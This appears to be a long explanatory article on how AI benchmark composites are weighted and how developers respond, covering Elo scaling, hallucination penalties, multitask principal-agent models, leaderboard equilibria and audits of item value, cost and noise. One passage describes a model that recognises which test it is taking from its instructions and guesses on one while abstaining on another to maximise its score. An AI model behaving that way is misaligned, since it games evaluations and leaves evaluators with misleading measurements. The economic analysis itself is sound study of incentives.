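The step is worth taking only if the risk is below 10% when nine objectives have been achieved, or below 20% when four have. An agent that has achieved nothing can accept any risk short of certainty, because its score can't go below zero. An agent that breaks a guardrail also gets the same score as one that does nothing, although a business would usually prefer the one that does nothing. Subtracting points for violations would discourage early risks too, but the company would have to decide how many completed objectives a violation should cancel out.

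### Ratings on a fixed scale

AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. A model's rating depends on the share of marking criteria it meets and on how its work compares with other models' work in quality of analysis and in presentation. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make these comparisons. Developers therefore gain when their models' reports look professional as well as when the content is right.

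To put the rating on the same scale as the other tests, the company computes

(Elo − 500) / 2000

and treats anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. With a weight of 15%, each 100 rating points are worth 0.75 index points. GPT-6 Astra's lead of about 85 points over GPT-5.6 Sol would be worth 0.6.

Ratings reward a dominant model for pulling further ahead much more than a mean win rate does. In the standard Elo formula, raising the share of wins against a fixed rival from 50% to 91% adds 400 rating points, and raising it from 91% to 99% adds about 400 more. Each step adds three points to the index, but the win rate rises by 41 percentage points in the first and only eight in the second.

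Improvement outside the fixed range of 500 to 2500 does not add to a model's points. The company sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000, so a model at 500 would win about 5% of comparisons with it. A weaker model gains no points until it passes 500, even if it improves considerably, and the scoring would give developers no reason to improve a model already above 2500. The company says it may move the range as models progress.

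It also freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so later releases can't change an older model's score. This avoids one weakness of the Borda count, but the rating still depends on which rival models were there at the time.

For version 5.0, the company cut CritPt from 70 problems to 40 by removing the 30 that seven leading models had all solved in five out of five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and ten of the others scores 57% on the full set but 25% on the remaining 40. If a new model fails some of the 30 easier problems, its index score does not fall.

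### When a guess pays

AA-Omniscience is the only test in the index with a separate score for avoiding wrong answers. A common argument is that grading by accuracy alone teaches models to guess, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know" and a lucky guess earns a mark. The two halves of AA-Omniscience are meant to change this incentive.

The effect depends on what "hallucination rate" means. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers. That can't be right, because the same article gives Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which add up to more than 100%. The company's figures fit a different definition, wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 had 46.6% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 35.9%, so it gave wrong answers to 0.359 × 53.4%, or 19.2%,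 of all questions. Subtracting 19.2 from 46.6 gives 27.4, the net score that the company published.

Suppose a model knows half the answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains when it doesn't know, its accuracy is 50% and its hallucination rate is 0%. If it always guesses, its accuracy rises to 55%, but its hallucination rate is 100% because every question it misses gets a wrong answer instead of an abstention.

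| Behaviour | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Accuracy at 10% plus non-hallucination at 5% | Accuracy alone at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 50% | 0% | 10.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Guesses | 55% | 100% | 5.5 points | 8.25 points |

A developer who teaches a model to guess gains 0.75 index points if only accuracy is scored, but loses 4.5 under the current rule. That penalty leaves the guessing model barely ahead of one that refuses every question, which would get 5 points for never being wrong.

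A model can still gain by guessing when it is fairly sure. If it guesses on one question and abstains on all the others it doesn't know, a right guess adds 10/N index points, where N is the number of questions in the test. A wrong guess subtracts 5/M, where M is the number of questions the model does not answer correctly. If M is half of N, the gain and the loss are equal, so guessing raises the model's expected score when its chance of being right is above 50%. If M is a tenth of N, the loss is five times the gain, and the chance must be above 83%.

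The rule is therefore stricter for models that know more. The benchmark's own net score, which the index does not use, subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so every model should guess when its chance of being right is above 50%. Version 4.0 of the index was stricter than the current one. It gave accuracy and non-hallucination equal weight, so a model that missed half the questions needed a 67% chance of being right before guessing would raise its expected score. Since version 4.1, accuracy has had twice the weight of non-hallucination.

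The rule can change how real models rank. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. At the current weights, those results would add 6.4 points to its index score, and Claude Opus 4.8's would add 7.9. If the full 15% were based on accuracy, GPT-5.5 would lead by 8.6 to 7.0.

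Google's models show how much a developer can raise its index score without adding knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had about the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro but a hallucination rate of 50%, down from 88%. Under version 4.0's weights, that reduction added 2.4 index points, more than half of the model's four-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Google may have had other reasons to reduce wrong answers, so the timing doesn't show that the index caused the change.

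Other tests in the index still reward guessing. Models must state their confidence in each HLE-Diamond answer, but only correct answers count towards the index. The model in the example would gain half an index point there by guessing on the questions it doesn't know. If it had to behave the same way on both tests, it would still score four points higher by abstaining. But if it can tell the tests apart, for example by their instructions, it would score highest by abstaining on AA-Omniscience and guessing on HLE-Diamond.

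## How a developer responds to the weights: an economic model

Economists worked out how rewards steer effort between tasks decades before anyone ranked language models. One case they studied was paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the opponents can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

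### Paying for some tasks and not others

In their model, an agent (the teacher) divides effort between several tasks, and a principal (the school) can pay only for results it can measure. A bonus for one task can also change how much effort the agent puts into the others. If drills leave less time for essays, the two are substitutes, and a bonus for drills draws effort away from essays. If work on one makes the other easier, they are complements, and the bonus increases effort on both.

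Let B1 be the value of one more unit of effort on basic skills, and B2 the value of one more unit on thinking skills, which the school can't measure. Let d be the effort that thinking skills lose for each unit that basic skills gain. If the test of basic skills is exact, the best bonus is

B1 − d·B2

If both kinds of skill are worth 1 and d is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5. If thinking skills are worth 2 instead, there should be no bonus. If the two kinds of skill are complements, d is negative and the bonus should be higher than B1.

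Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case in which a fixed wage is best even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. If the job is worthless without care, and the builder can freely move attention between care and speed, any bonus for speed makes the job worthless. The argument relies on the builder doing some good work without a bonus, so Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their work up to a point.

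An AI developer has to divide limited staff, data and computing power among the abilities it wants a model to have. Training on more code might improve the model's general reasoning, or it might displace text in less common languages. An ability that no benchmark tests suffers only when training for other abilities displaces its data or other resources. Customers also pay developers for some abilities that benchmarks leave out, which limits the damage.

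### From weights to training

Haupt and colleagues adapt this theory to benchmarks. The benchmark's designer publishes the weights, and a single developer then decides how to train its model.

The developer can put effort into several activities, such as pretraining on raw text, fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning. The list a gives the amount of each. The list y gives the model's results on the items:

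y = Aa + ε

The table A has a row for each item and a column for each activity. Each entry is how much one unit of the activity raises the expected result on the item. The last term, ε, is noise, which comes from luck in training or testing and averages zero. A second table, Σ, has the variance of the noise on each item along its diagonal, and its other entries show how much the noise on two items varies together.

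Training costs

½a'Ca

where C is a table of costs, and the mark ' means that a list or table has its rows and columns swapped so that the multiplication works. With one activity the cost is ½Ca², so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. With several, the entries off the diagonal of C show whether activities are substitutes or complements.

The composite score is v'y, the weighted sum of the item results, where v is the list of weights. The developer wants a high score but dislikes cost and risk, so it maximises

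v'Aa − ½a'Ca − (r/2)·v'Σv

These terms are the expected score, the cost of training and a penalty for risk. The penalty depends on the variance of the score, v'Σv, and on the developer's risk aversion, r, which is zero for a developer that cares only about the average outcome.

More effort pays until the next unit adds as much to cost as to the expected score. That happens when A'v = Ca, so the developer's best response is

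a* = C⁻¹A'v

A'v lists how much one unit of each activity adds to the composite. When there is only one activity, multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of the cost table, is the same as dividing by cost. When there are several, it also accounts for how the activities affect each other's costs.

The resulting gains on the items are Aa*, or AC⁻¹A'v. Haupt and colleagues call the first part of this expression improvability:

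M = AC⁻¹A'

The gains are then Mv. The entry of M for items j and k is how much the result on j rises when the designer adds one unit to the weight of k. It is large if the same training helps both items, and negative if training for k crowds out j.

Finally, let w be the list of welfare weights, which say how much a unit of improvement on each item is worth to people. The designer wants the highest surplus, meaning the value of the gains minus the cost of training and the cost of risk:

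W(v) = w'Mv − ½v'Mv − (r/2)·v'Σv

Surplus is highest when (M + rΣ)v = Mw, so the best weights are

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

### Two items, three sets of weights

Suppose there are two items, each with its own training activity. One unit of effort raises item 1 by two units or item 2 by one, and effort costs the same on both. For the same weight, the developer puts twice as much effort into item 1, and each unit achieves twice as much, so item 1 improves four times as much. M therefore has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

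Suppose also that improvement on item 1 is worth only 0.1 per unit, against 1 for item 2. The noise on each item has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the noise on the other, and r is 1. For independent items, the formula for the best weight on item j reduces to

w_j · M_j / (M_j + r·σ_j)

where M_j is the item's improvability and σ_j its noise variance. This gives 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.08 for item 1 and 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 for item 2. The table compares these weights with the best equal weights, and with the best way to divide the same total of 0.4.

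| | Best equal weights | Same total, best split | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on items 1 and 2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.03 and 0.37 | 0.08 and 0.5 |
| Gains on items 1 and 2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.11 and 0.37 | 0.32 and 0.5 |
| Value of the gains | 0.28 | 0.383 | 0.532 |
| Cost of training | 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.138 |
| Cost of risk | 0.04 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Surplus | 0.14 | 0.243 | 0.266 |

Under equal weights, the developer makes four fifths of the improvement on the nearly worthless item. The best weights almost double the surplus. Most of that gain comes from dividing the weight differently, and only a little from raising the total weight.

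In this model, the total of the weights determines how hard the developer works. Doubling every weight would leave any ranking unchanged but double the developer's effort. A real benchmark's weights usually add up to 1, and how much a point is worth to a developer depends on the market. If each point of a plain average, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, were worth one unit to this developer, surplus would be −0.175, because the developer would spend more on item 1 than the improvement is worth. Designers can rarely control how much a point is worth, so the model is more useful for choosing the proportions between weights. Here the valuable item should have about six times the weight of the cheap one.

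### Cheap items are not the problem in themselves

When items are equally valuable and equally noisy, the formula implies that those on which models improve with little effort should get more weight. The next table keeps improvability the same but changes the other assumptions.

| Value of items 1 and 2 | Cost of risk | Best weights on items 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 1 | r = 1 | 0.08 and 0.5 |
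| 0.1 and 1 | none | 0.1 and 1 |
| 1 and 1 | r = 1 | 0.8 and 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | none | 1 and 1 |

If the two items are worth the same, the one that takes fewer resources to improve gets more weight. Item 1 has a low weight in the original example only because it is worth little.

If there is no noise, or the developer doesn't mind risk, the best weights equal the welfare weights and don't depend on how improvable each item is. The developer then earns exactly what each improvement is worth to people, and it stops training when the next improvement would cost more than that. It rightly does more work on items that are cheaper to improve.

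A wrong weight still does more harm on items that are easier to improve. Without noise, the surplus lost on an independent item is half its improvability times the square of the error in its weight. A weight that is 0.2 too high reduces surplus by 0.08 on item 1 but by only 0.02 on item 2. A designer with limited time to work out what items are worth should therefore start with the ones that are easiest to improve.

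Real items are rarely independent, because a few training activities affect thousands of them. Suppose a single activity, at level a, raises both items equally and costs the developer ½a². The best weights are then about 0.37 on each, even though item 2 is worth ten times as much as item 1, because no weighting can make the developer improve one without the other. If item 2 is also four times as noisy, item 1 should get four times its weight, because item 1 measures the same progress more precisely. A designer can therefore include an item that matters little in itself if training for it also improves what matters.

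### Points that add no ability

Haupt and colleagues assume that society values the benchmark results themselves, so a point is worth the same however the developer earns it. That assumption is doubtful when a developer can train on material resembling the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 theory is more general because it separates the value of effort from its effect on the measurement, so it can also cover manipulation. As an example of manipulation, they mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

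The difference can reverse the result. Suppose a benchmark has one item and no noise. An amount a of genuine training costs ½a², and each unit adds one point to the score and one unit of value. Benchmark-specific training also adds one point per unit, but it adds no value and costs a quarter as much for the same amount. At a weight of v, the developer does v units of genuine training and 4v units of benchmark-specific training.

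If the designer believes every point is worth 1, the formula gives a weight of 1. The score then rises by five points, only one of which reflects real ability. Training costs 2.5 in total, so the true surplus is −1.5. The best weight is 0.2, the average value of a point earned this way, and it yields a surplus of 0.1.

An item can therefore deserve a low weight because developers can easily earn its points without improving the model. The welfare weight has to reflect the kind of training developers would actually do, not just the importance of the item's subject.

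### Risk, ceilings and competition

The penalty for risk is also questionable. In the model, noise does not change how much the developer trains for given weights, because a* doesn't depend on Σ. Noisy items get less weight only because the designer counts the developer's dislike of risk as a loss to society. An employer has to care about this dislike because workers want compensation for uncertain pay. A benchmark designer doesn't have to compensate developers, and a large company may hardly mind an unlucky score. If the developer's risk aversion, r, is near zero, any reason to give noisy items less weight would have to come from outside the model, such as the misleading rankings they produce.

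The model assumes linearity in two places. One is the composite, where Haupt and colleagues cite two results to defend the assumption. If an agent works continuously and can see results accumulate, a linear reward does as well as any more complicated reward under the same assumptions about risk and noise. Linear rewards are also robust when the principal doesn't know the agent's costs.

The model also assumes that each unit of effort adds the same amount to a score, which fails as an item approaches its maximum. In an extension, Haupt and colleagues allow both the effect and the cost of training to follow curves. The formula keeps the same form, but M now depends on how much training the developer does, and therefore on the weights. The designer has to find weights that satisfy the formula with the value of M they produce. Several sets of weights may do this, not all of them optimal, so Haupt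 and colleagues suggest searching directly for the weights that give the highest surplus.

The right weights therefore change as models improve. If item 2 is nearly saturated and its improvability has fallen from 1 to 0.1, the formula gives it a weight of about 0.09 instead of 0.5. But the formula is based on small changes, so it gives little guidance about a developer that might let an old ability collapse once the item testing it hardly counts.

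In another extension, two identical developers compete for a prize, and only the winner's model goes into use. Each developer's training still follows C⁻¹A'v, multiplied by a number that grows with the gap between the prizes for winning and losing. The formula for the best weights stays the same except for two changes. It halves each welfare weight, because both developers pay for training but people benefit from only one model, and it replaces r with a number that depends on the prize gap.

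That number is negative when the prize gap is so large that developers overspend on training. The designer should then move weight towards items that are noisy or hard to improve, which weakens the incentive. In the two-item example, this happens once the gap exceeds about 1.8. At a gap of 3.55 the number is −0.5, and item 2 should have 17.5 times the weight of item 1, although it is worth only ten times as much. An item that is easy to improve can then get less weight than a hard one of equal value. This exception to the earlier result may apply in a market where first place brings far more business than second.

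### Values that the designer does not know

The designer must also know w and M to use the formula. Haupt and colleagues audit real test items using rough substitutes for value, improvability and noise, but they don't calculate a complete set of best weights.

A benchmark designer may not know about all the tasks people care about. Truong, Wang and colleagues prove in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026) that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome in this situation, because for any such set there are possible circumstances in which the developer neglects something important that it leaves out.

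Truong and colleagues propose keeping the tasks private and scoring the model on one chosen at random. The developer then does best by training for everything it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator doesn't know about. The result is the best possible if the developer's beliefs match what people need, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the two diverge. With scores between 0 and 1, if the developer's beliefs misplace a tenth of the probability, the result could fall short of the best possible by up to 0.4 under the bound they prove.

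A score from one random task is also very noisy. Haupt and colleagues treat noise as a disadvantage, whereas this method relies on uncertainty and assumes that developers care only about their expected score. Testing more tasks reduces the noise, but developers also learn more about what to expect next time. If an evaluator drew ten tasks a week from a universe of 10,000, the bound on the loss would reach about 0.2 after a year, even for a developer that began with correct beliefs. Truong and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators have to keep adding new kinds of tasks, not just new questions of the same kind.

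### A race that cannot settle

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) make the opposite assumption, that extra training for a benchmark raises the score and nothing else. In their setup, the benchmark designer wants the ranking to reflect each model's underlying quality, which the developers know and the designer doesn't.

Each developer chooses how much benchmark-specific training to do, and its payoff is the reward for its final rank minus the cost of that training. Chen and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. They assume that better models score higher after equal training, that extra training has diminishing returns, and that catching up is no easier for a weaker model at higher scores.

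Under these assumptions, any equilibrium ranks the models correctly. Suppose a weaker model were ahead. If its developer thought the higher rank worth the cost, the stronger model's developer could gain at least as much by overtaking it, at no greater cost. One of the developers would therefore want to change its choice, so this could not be an equilibrium.

Developers also do no benchmark-specific training in equilibrium. The lowest-ranked developer gains nothing from training that doesn't move it up, so it does none. The developer above it can then stop without losing its place, and the same reasoning applies to each developer further up the ranking.

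But often no equilibrium exists. Suppose model B is just behind model A, first place is worth 100 more than second, and B's developer could overtake A by spending 10. B's developer then gains by training more, which gives A's developer a reason to respond. If the contest becomes so expensive that B's developer gives up, A's developer can save money by training less, which makes overtaking attractive again. The same happens anywhere in the table where moving up one place costs less than it brings in.

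The abstract states without qualification that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the theorem depends on this comparison of costs and rewards. It also covers only equilibria in which each developer picks a definite amount of training rather than randomising. Overtaking is likely to cost little when scores are close together. Chen and colleagues give as examples MMLU and HellaSwag, on which leading models all do well, and Humanity's Last Exam, on which early scores were all low.

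The proposed solution, tune-before-test, comes from earlier research. The evaluator trains every submitted model on the same benchmark data before scoring it. Extra training has diminishing returns, so a developer then has to do far more of it to move up a place in the ranking. If the evaluator does enough training, no developer has a reason to add more, and the correct ranking becomes an equilibrium.

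Chen and colleagues tested this on WinoGrande with five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using size as a stand-in for quality. They trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each and fitted a curve to its scores. Without any shared training, 18 extra steps for one model would have changed the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps.

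The larger figure is an extrapolation to about 128 times the longest observed run, so its exact size is unreliable. Results from one model family are also weak evidence about rivals with different methods and data. The evaluator would have to pay for the training and have enough access to each model to do it, which is a problem when developers keep their models private. Chen and colleagues add that the procedure makes it harder to separate what a model can already do from how well it learns during the test.

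The economic model treats benchmark-specific training as a single quantity, so it doesn't predict which of a composite's tasks developers would choose. It does show that the weights can't always prevent wasteful training. Even a benchmark made up entirely of valuable items can lead to it if a place in the ranking is worth much more than it costs to gain.

### Rivals with different strengths

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, use a game to analyse whether developers that pursue the same score end up building the same model. Developers in the game invest in several categories, such as coding and mathematics. Each wants to maximise its chance of beating its rivals, averaged across categories using published weights, minus its costs.

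In this game, the reward for improving in a category is the category's weight times the slope of the win probability. With the standard logistic curve, one unit of improvement against an equal rival adds about 0.25 to the chance of winning. Against a rival two units ahead or behind, it adds about 0.10, and at four units about 0.02. Two developers facing the same published weights can therefore have quite different incentives to invest.

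If developers are equally good at turning investment into ability, there is an equilibrium in which they all build models with the same strengths, but if they differ, they may specialise. In one example with two equally weighted categories, developers have opposite strengths, and each is four times as productive in its strong category as in the other. At equilibrium, each invests only in its strong category, so a plain average would not make these developers alike.

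Different production methods can also lead to nearly identical models. In another example, one category has 65% of the weight. The two developers invest in entirely different activities but end up with almost exactly the same balance of abilities, because each uses whichever activity best raises that category.

Raman and colleagues then looked at ratings from LM Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The data run from March 2024 to September 2026, and the main analysis uses eight categories available throughout. For 106 new flagship releases by 12 developers, they compared the improvement in each category with how far the developer had previously lagged behind the best rival in that category.

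Developers improved more where they had been further behind. Each extra ten points of lag was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement, after allowing for each developer's usual progress in a category and general progress in that quarter. Unluckily low ratings would tend to produce this pattern by chance, but correcting for them barely changed the estimate. The pattern seems to come mainly from developers' own weaknesses rather than from unusually strong rivals.

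Overall ratings also drew closer together between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Yet some differences in strengths persisted. Relative to their overall ratings, Anthropic and Cohere were consistently weaker in the English category and stronger in creative writing, respectively. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was either above its expected rating in every quarter or below it in every quarter.

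These results fit a model in which developers work on their weak spots because those are easy to improve, but they also fit other explanations, such as customer complaints, better training data or methods that spread between companies. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused the changes. They did not compare periods with different category weights, so their data can't show whether giving a category more weight would have led developers to train more for it.

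## Weighting test items by their value to people

Haupt and colleagues audited real test items, estimating for each one how much people gain when a model improves on it, what resources that improvement takes and how noisy the item's results are. The audit covers OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending to a description), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), ARC-Challenge (school science) and MathQA (mathematics word problems).

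### From a worker survey to a test question

The values come from WORKBank, a database built from a survey of 1,500 workers in 104 occupations (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025, *Future of Work with AI Agents*). The workers rated 844 computer-based tasks from their own lines of work. They said how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), and how much collaboration between worker and AI the task would need.

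Haupt and colleagues linked these work tasks to test questions through 24 broad work activities, such as getting information or scheduling work. Each activity has an automation score, the share of its tasks with an average rating of at least 3.5. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, then ranked the five activities most relevant to each item. The item's value is

w = a1 + a2/2 + a3/3 + a4/4 + a5/5

where a1 is the score of the top-ranked activity, a2 that of the second, and so on. The top activity gets 44% of the weight. The collaboration question gives each item a second value in the same way, for augmentation, meaning AI that works alongside a person.

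Most OLMES items involve processing information and solving problems. Only 6% of the automation weighting fell on activities where workers welcome AI both as a replacement for their own effort and as a partner. Between 27% and 29% fell on activities where they want little AI involvement of either kind. Two people labelled 28 of the items by hand, and their labels put 8.5% and 10.2% of the automation weighting on the activities where workers welcome both. Claude's labels for the same items put 4.4% there. The share is low in all three cases, but its size depends on the labeller.

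Rankings of individual items are less reliable. When Haupt and colleagues replaced Claude with GPT-5.2, the new item values had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the old ones for automation and 0.50 for augmentation. Giving all five activities equal weight cut the automation correlation to 0.33. The labels can also be superficial. One worked example they gave Claude asks for the least common multiple of the intervals at which three bells ring, and the model answer lists "scheduling work" among the relevant activities because the bells ring on a schedule.

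The automation question also measured how much workers wanted to hand a task over, which can differ from how much an improvement would be worth to them. Shao and colleagues found that 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45% did not trust its accuracy or reliability, and 23% feared losing their jobs. Someone who rejects AI because it makes mistakes might benefit a great deal from a more accurate model, yet the audit would give that improvement a low value. The collaboration question has a similar problem. A worker may say that a task needs a lot of collaboration because AI can't do it alone, and the audit counts this as a wish for AI's help.

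### Does mathematics deserve less weight?

The audit compared 317 test items by their value for automation and for augmentation. One item dominates another if its value is at least as high for both and higher for at least one. General-knowledge items dominated all 52 mathematics items.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only eight of the 317 items were not dominated by another item. Other items also dominated 257 of the 265 general-knowledge items (97%). If those eight had been picked at random, all of them would have been general-knowledge items about 23% of the time.

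Comparing the full range of values gives better evidence. Mathematics items had lower values at almost every point in the distribution. The difference was statistically clear for augmentation (p < 0.001) and borderline for automation (p = 0.044). The two human labellers also valued mathematics less, but disagreed about how much. On a 1-to-5 scale, the augmentation gap was 0.80 for one labeller and 0.09 for the other.

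Even if all these labels are correct, the conclusion about mathematics benchmarks could be wrong. Few workers need an AI that solves exam problems, but training on such problems might improve a model's reasoning about contracts, budgets or code. Suppose a one-point gain in mathematics is worth 0.1 in itself, and a one-point gain in any of ten other abilities is worth 1. If training that adds one point in mathematics also adds 0.05 points to each of the others, its total value is 0.6, six times the value of the mathematics gain alone. The formula can include these indirect gains through improvability, but the comparison of mathematics with general knowledge leaves them out.

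Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on spillovers in *EvoLM*, for which they trained more than 100 small models from scratch with varying amounts of each kind of training. Their fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so any change on other tests is a side effect. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning for two fine-tuned models.

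| Model size | Mathematics tests | Tests of code, logic, tables and common sense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.8% to 17.5% | 23.8% to 28.2% |
| 4 billion parameters | 22.0% to 27.8% | 27.9% to 29.6% |

The smaller model gained almost as much outside mathematics as within it, while the larger one gained much less. With repeated fine-tuning on the same problems, accuracy outside mathematics peaked after two to four passes and then fell, while accuracy in mathematics kept rising until about the eighth. Extra pretraining on mathematical text also gradually lowered scores on general tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA, although mixing in some ordinary text made the drop smaller.

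Transfer from mathematics therefore exists, but it can be small or even negative. These models are too small to show how much transfer there is in today's leading models. Until someone measures that, the audit is a reason to question the weight given to mathematics benchmarks, but not to reduce it.

### What it costs to improve an item

Haupt and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter models from the same collection to estimate training costs. For each item and each kind of training, they fitted a straight line between the amount of training and the model's probability of answering correctly. They then divided the price of one unit of training by the line's slope to get the cost of improvement. The published medians appear to be the cost of raising the probability from 0 to 1, so the table also shows the cost of a ten-point gain.

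| Cheapest kind of training | Share of items | Median cost, 0 to 1 | Median cost, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50.3% | $8,500 | $850 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.4% | $104,000 | $10,400 |
| Pretraining | 14.3% | $250,000 | $25,000 |

Haupt and colleagues conclude that a plain average would steer developers towards items that respond to fine-tuning. This may well be true, but the cost estimates are weak evidence for it. The fine-tuning examples were all mathematics problems, so the estimated cost of improving a HellaSwag item about dog tricks is the cost of improving it by teaching the model mathematics. A developer would use more relevant examples, which might cost less or more.

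The estimated effects are also tiny. At the audit's price of $0.0002 per example, the whole pool of 500,000 fine-tuning examples is worth about $100. At the median cost, $100 would raise an item's probability by just over one percentage point. The dog-tricks item ranks about 1,490th cheapest of almost 15,000, but the 95% confidence interval for its rank runs from 194 to 13,373.

Haupt and colleagues' price per example is questionable. They assume that an example has 250 tokens and that a model generates it at $2.40 per million tokens, which comes to $0.0006, three times their figure. Their figure is lower because they multiply the input cost by 0.75 and the output cost by 0.25, without explaining why. A higher price would make fine-tuning the cheapest route for fewer items.

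Pricing items one at a time also hides the main advantage of broad training. Suppose $1,000 of fine-tuning raises ten items by one point each, while $1,000 of pretraining raises 1,000 items by a tenth of a point each. Raising any one of those ten items by a point costs ten times as much with pretraining. But pretraining adds 100 points in total and fine-tuning only ten, so a developer that wants a high average would choose pretraining.

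### Noisy items in a quiet benchmark

To estimate noise, the audit used *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of models trained several times from different random seeds. A seed is a number that sets a model's starting state and the order of its training data. Haupt and colleagues compared eight runs of a 410-million-parameter model at ten points during training. The typical standard deviation between runs was 0.26 for a HellaSwag item and 0.07 for an MMLU item.

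Part of this difference is due to difficulty, since right-or-wrong results vary most when a model has a 50% chance of success. If p is the share of correct answers, dividing the standard deviation by √(p(1 − p)) corrects for this. After the correction, HellaSwag still had about three times the noise of MMLU (0.62 against 0.20). Haupt and colleagues attribute the excess to HellaSwag's wrong endings, which its creators selected to fool weak models. This makes the right ending and the best wrong one so close that a small change in the model can reverse its choice.

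The model's runs on MMLU mostly agreed with each other, but often on a wrong answer. It answered the median item correctly only 16% of the time, which is worse than guessing among four options, so MMLU's low figure is not a sign of precision.

The order reverses for the benchmark as a whole. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed. The models' overall scores had an average standard deviation of 0.21 points on HellaSwag and 0.57 on MMLU.

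This can happen because independent errors cancel out across thousands of items, but shared errors do not. If items varied independently by the amounts in the audit, HellaSwag's 10,042 items would give an overall standard deviation of 0.26/√10,042, or about 0.26 points, close to the observed 0.21. MMLU's 14,042 items would give about 0.06 points, but the observed figure is more than nine times larger. The models and test conditions differ, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests many MMLU items go right or wrong together. This is likely because weak models favour one answer letter throughout. When Madaan and colleagues had the models choose between answer texts instead of letters, the standard deviation on MMLU fell to 0.22.

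*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found the same order in larger models. It measured noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its last 30 saved versions, divided by its average score. Its signal-to-noise ratio compares the largest score gap between models trained with similar compute to that noise.

| Model size (billion parameters) | HellaSwag noise | MMLU noise | HellaSwag signal-to-noise | MMLU signal-to-noise |
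|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 39.8 | 14.5 |
| 7 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 23.9 | 3.4 |
| 13 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 17.8 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 8.2 | 5.2 |

Cutting HellaSwag's weight because its individual items are noisy would therefore be a mistake. The formula's penalty for noise depends on how items vary together, but the audit measured only how much each item varies by itself.

### Weighting by use

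Workers' wishes are only one possible source of values. In *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, published on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen proposes weighting AI abilities by how people use them, much as a price index weights goods by what households buy. The simplest weights would be time spent on each use, though Cowen thinks willingness to pay would probably be better. People mostly ask for help with things like homework, travel plans, recipes and routine legal questions, while many benchmarks focus on very hard problems.

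Cowen expects a usage-weighted measure to show faster past progress than hard benchmarks do, but slower future progress, because many everyday answers are already nearly as good as they can be. He offers no data to test this, and he notes that the basket changes over time. Suppose models improve by 30 points on everyday advice and by 10 on programming. If advice falls from 90% of use to 50% over the same period, and programming makes up the rest, total progress is 28 points with the old weights and 20 with the new ones.

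Usage weights favour what AI can already do. If a model is useless for some job, nobody uses it there, so the job gets no weight and developers get no credit for fixing the problem. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Anthropic's Claude.ai in December 2024 and January 2025. If all 104 occupations in the survey counted equally, those ten would get 9.6% of the weight. Some of the difference may reflect the sizes of the occupations, and the figure could be quite different today because AI use has grown so much since then.

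Time is a particularly awkward unit for weighting because a job loses nine-tenths of its weight when a better model cuts it from ten minutes to one. Willingness to pay avoids this but gives more influence to people with more money. Heavy use also doesn't mean further improvement is worth much, especially when the answers are already good, although it is a reason to make sure they don't get worse.

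### Weighting by wages

Wages measure what employers pay for work, whether or not anyone uses AI for it yet. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used wages to choose the occupations for a benchmark of office work. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Experienced professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work.

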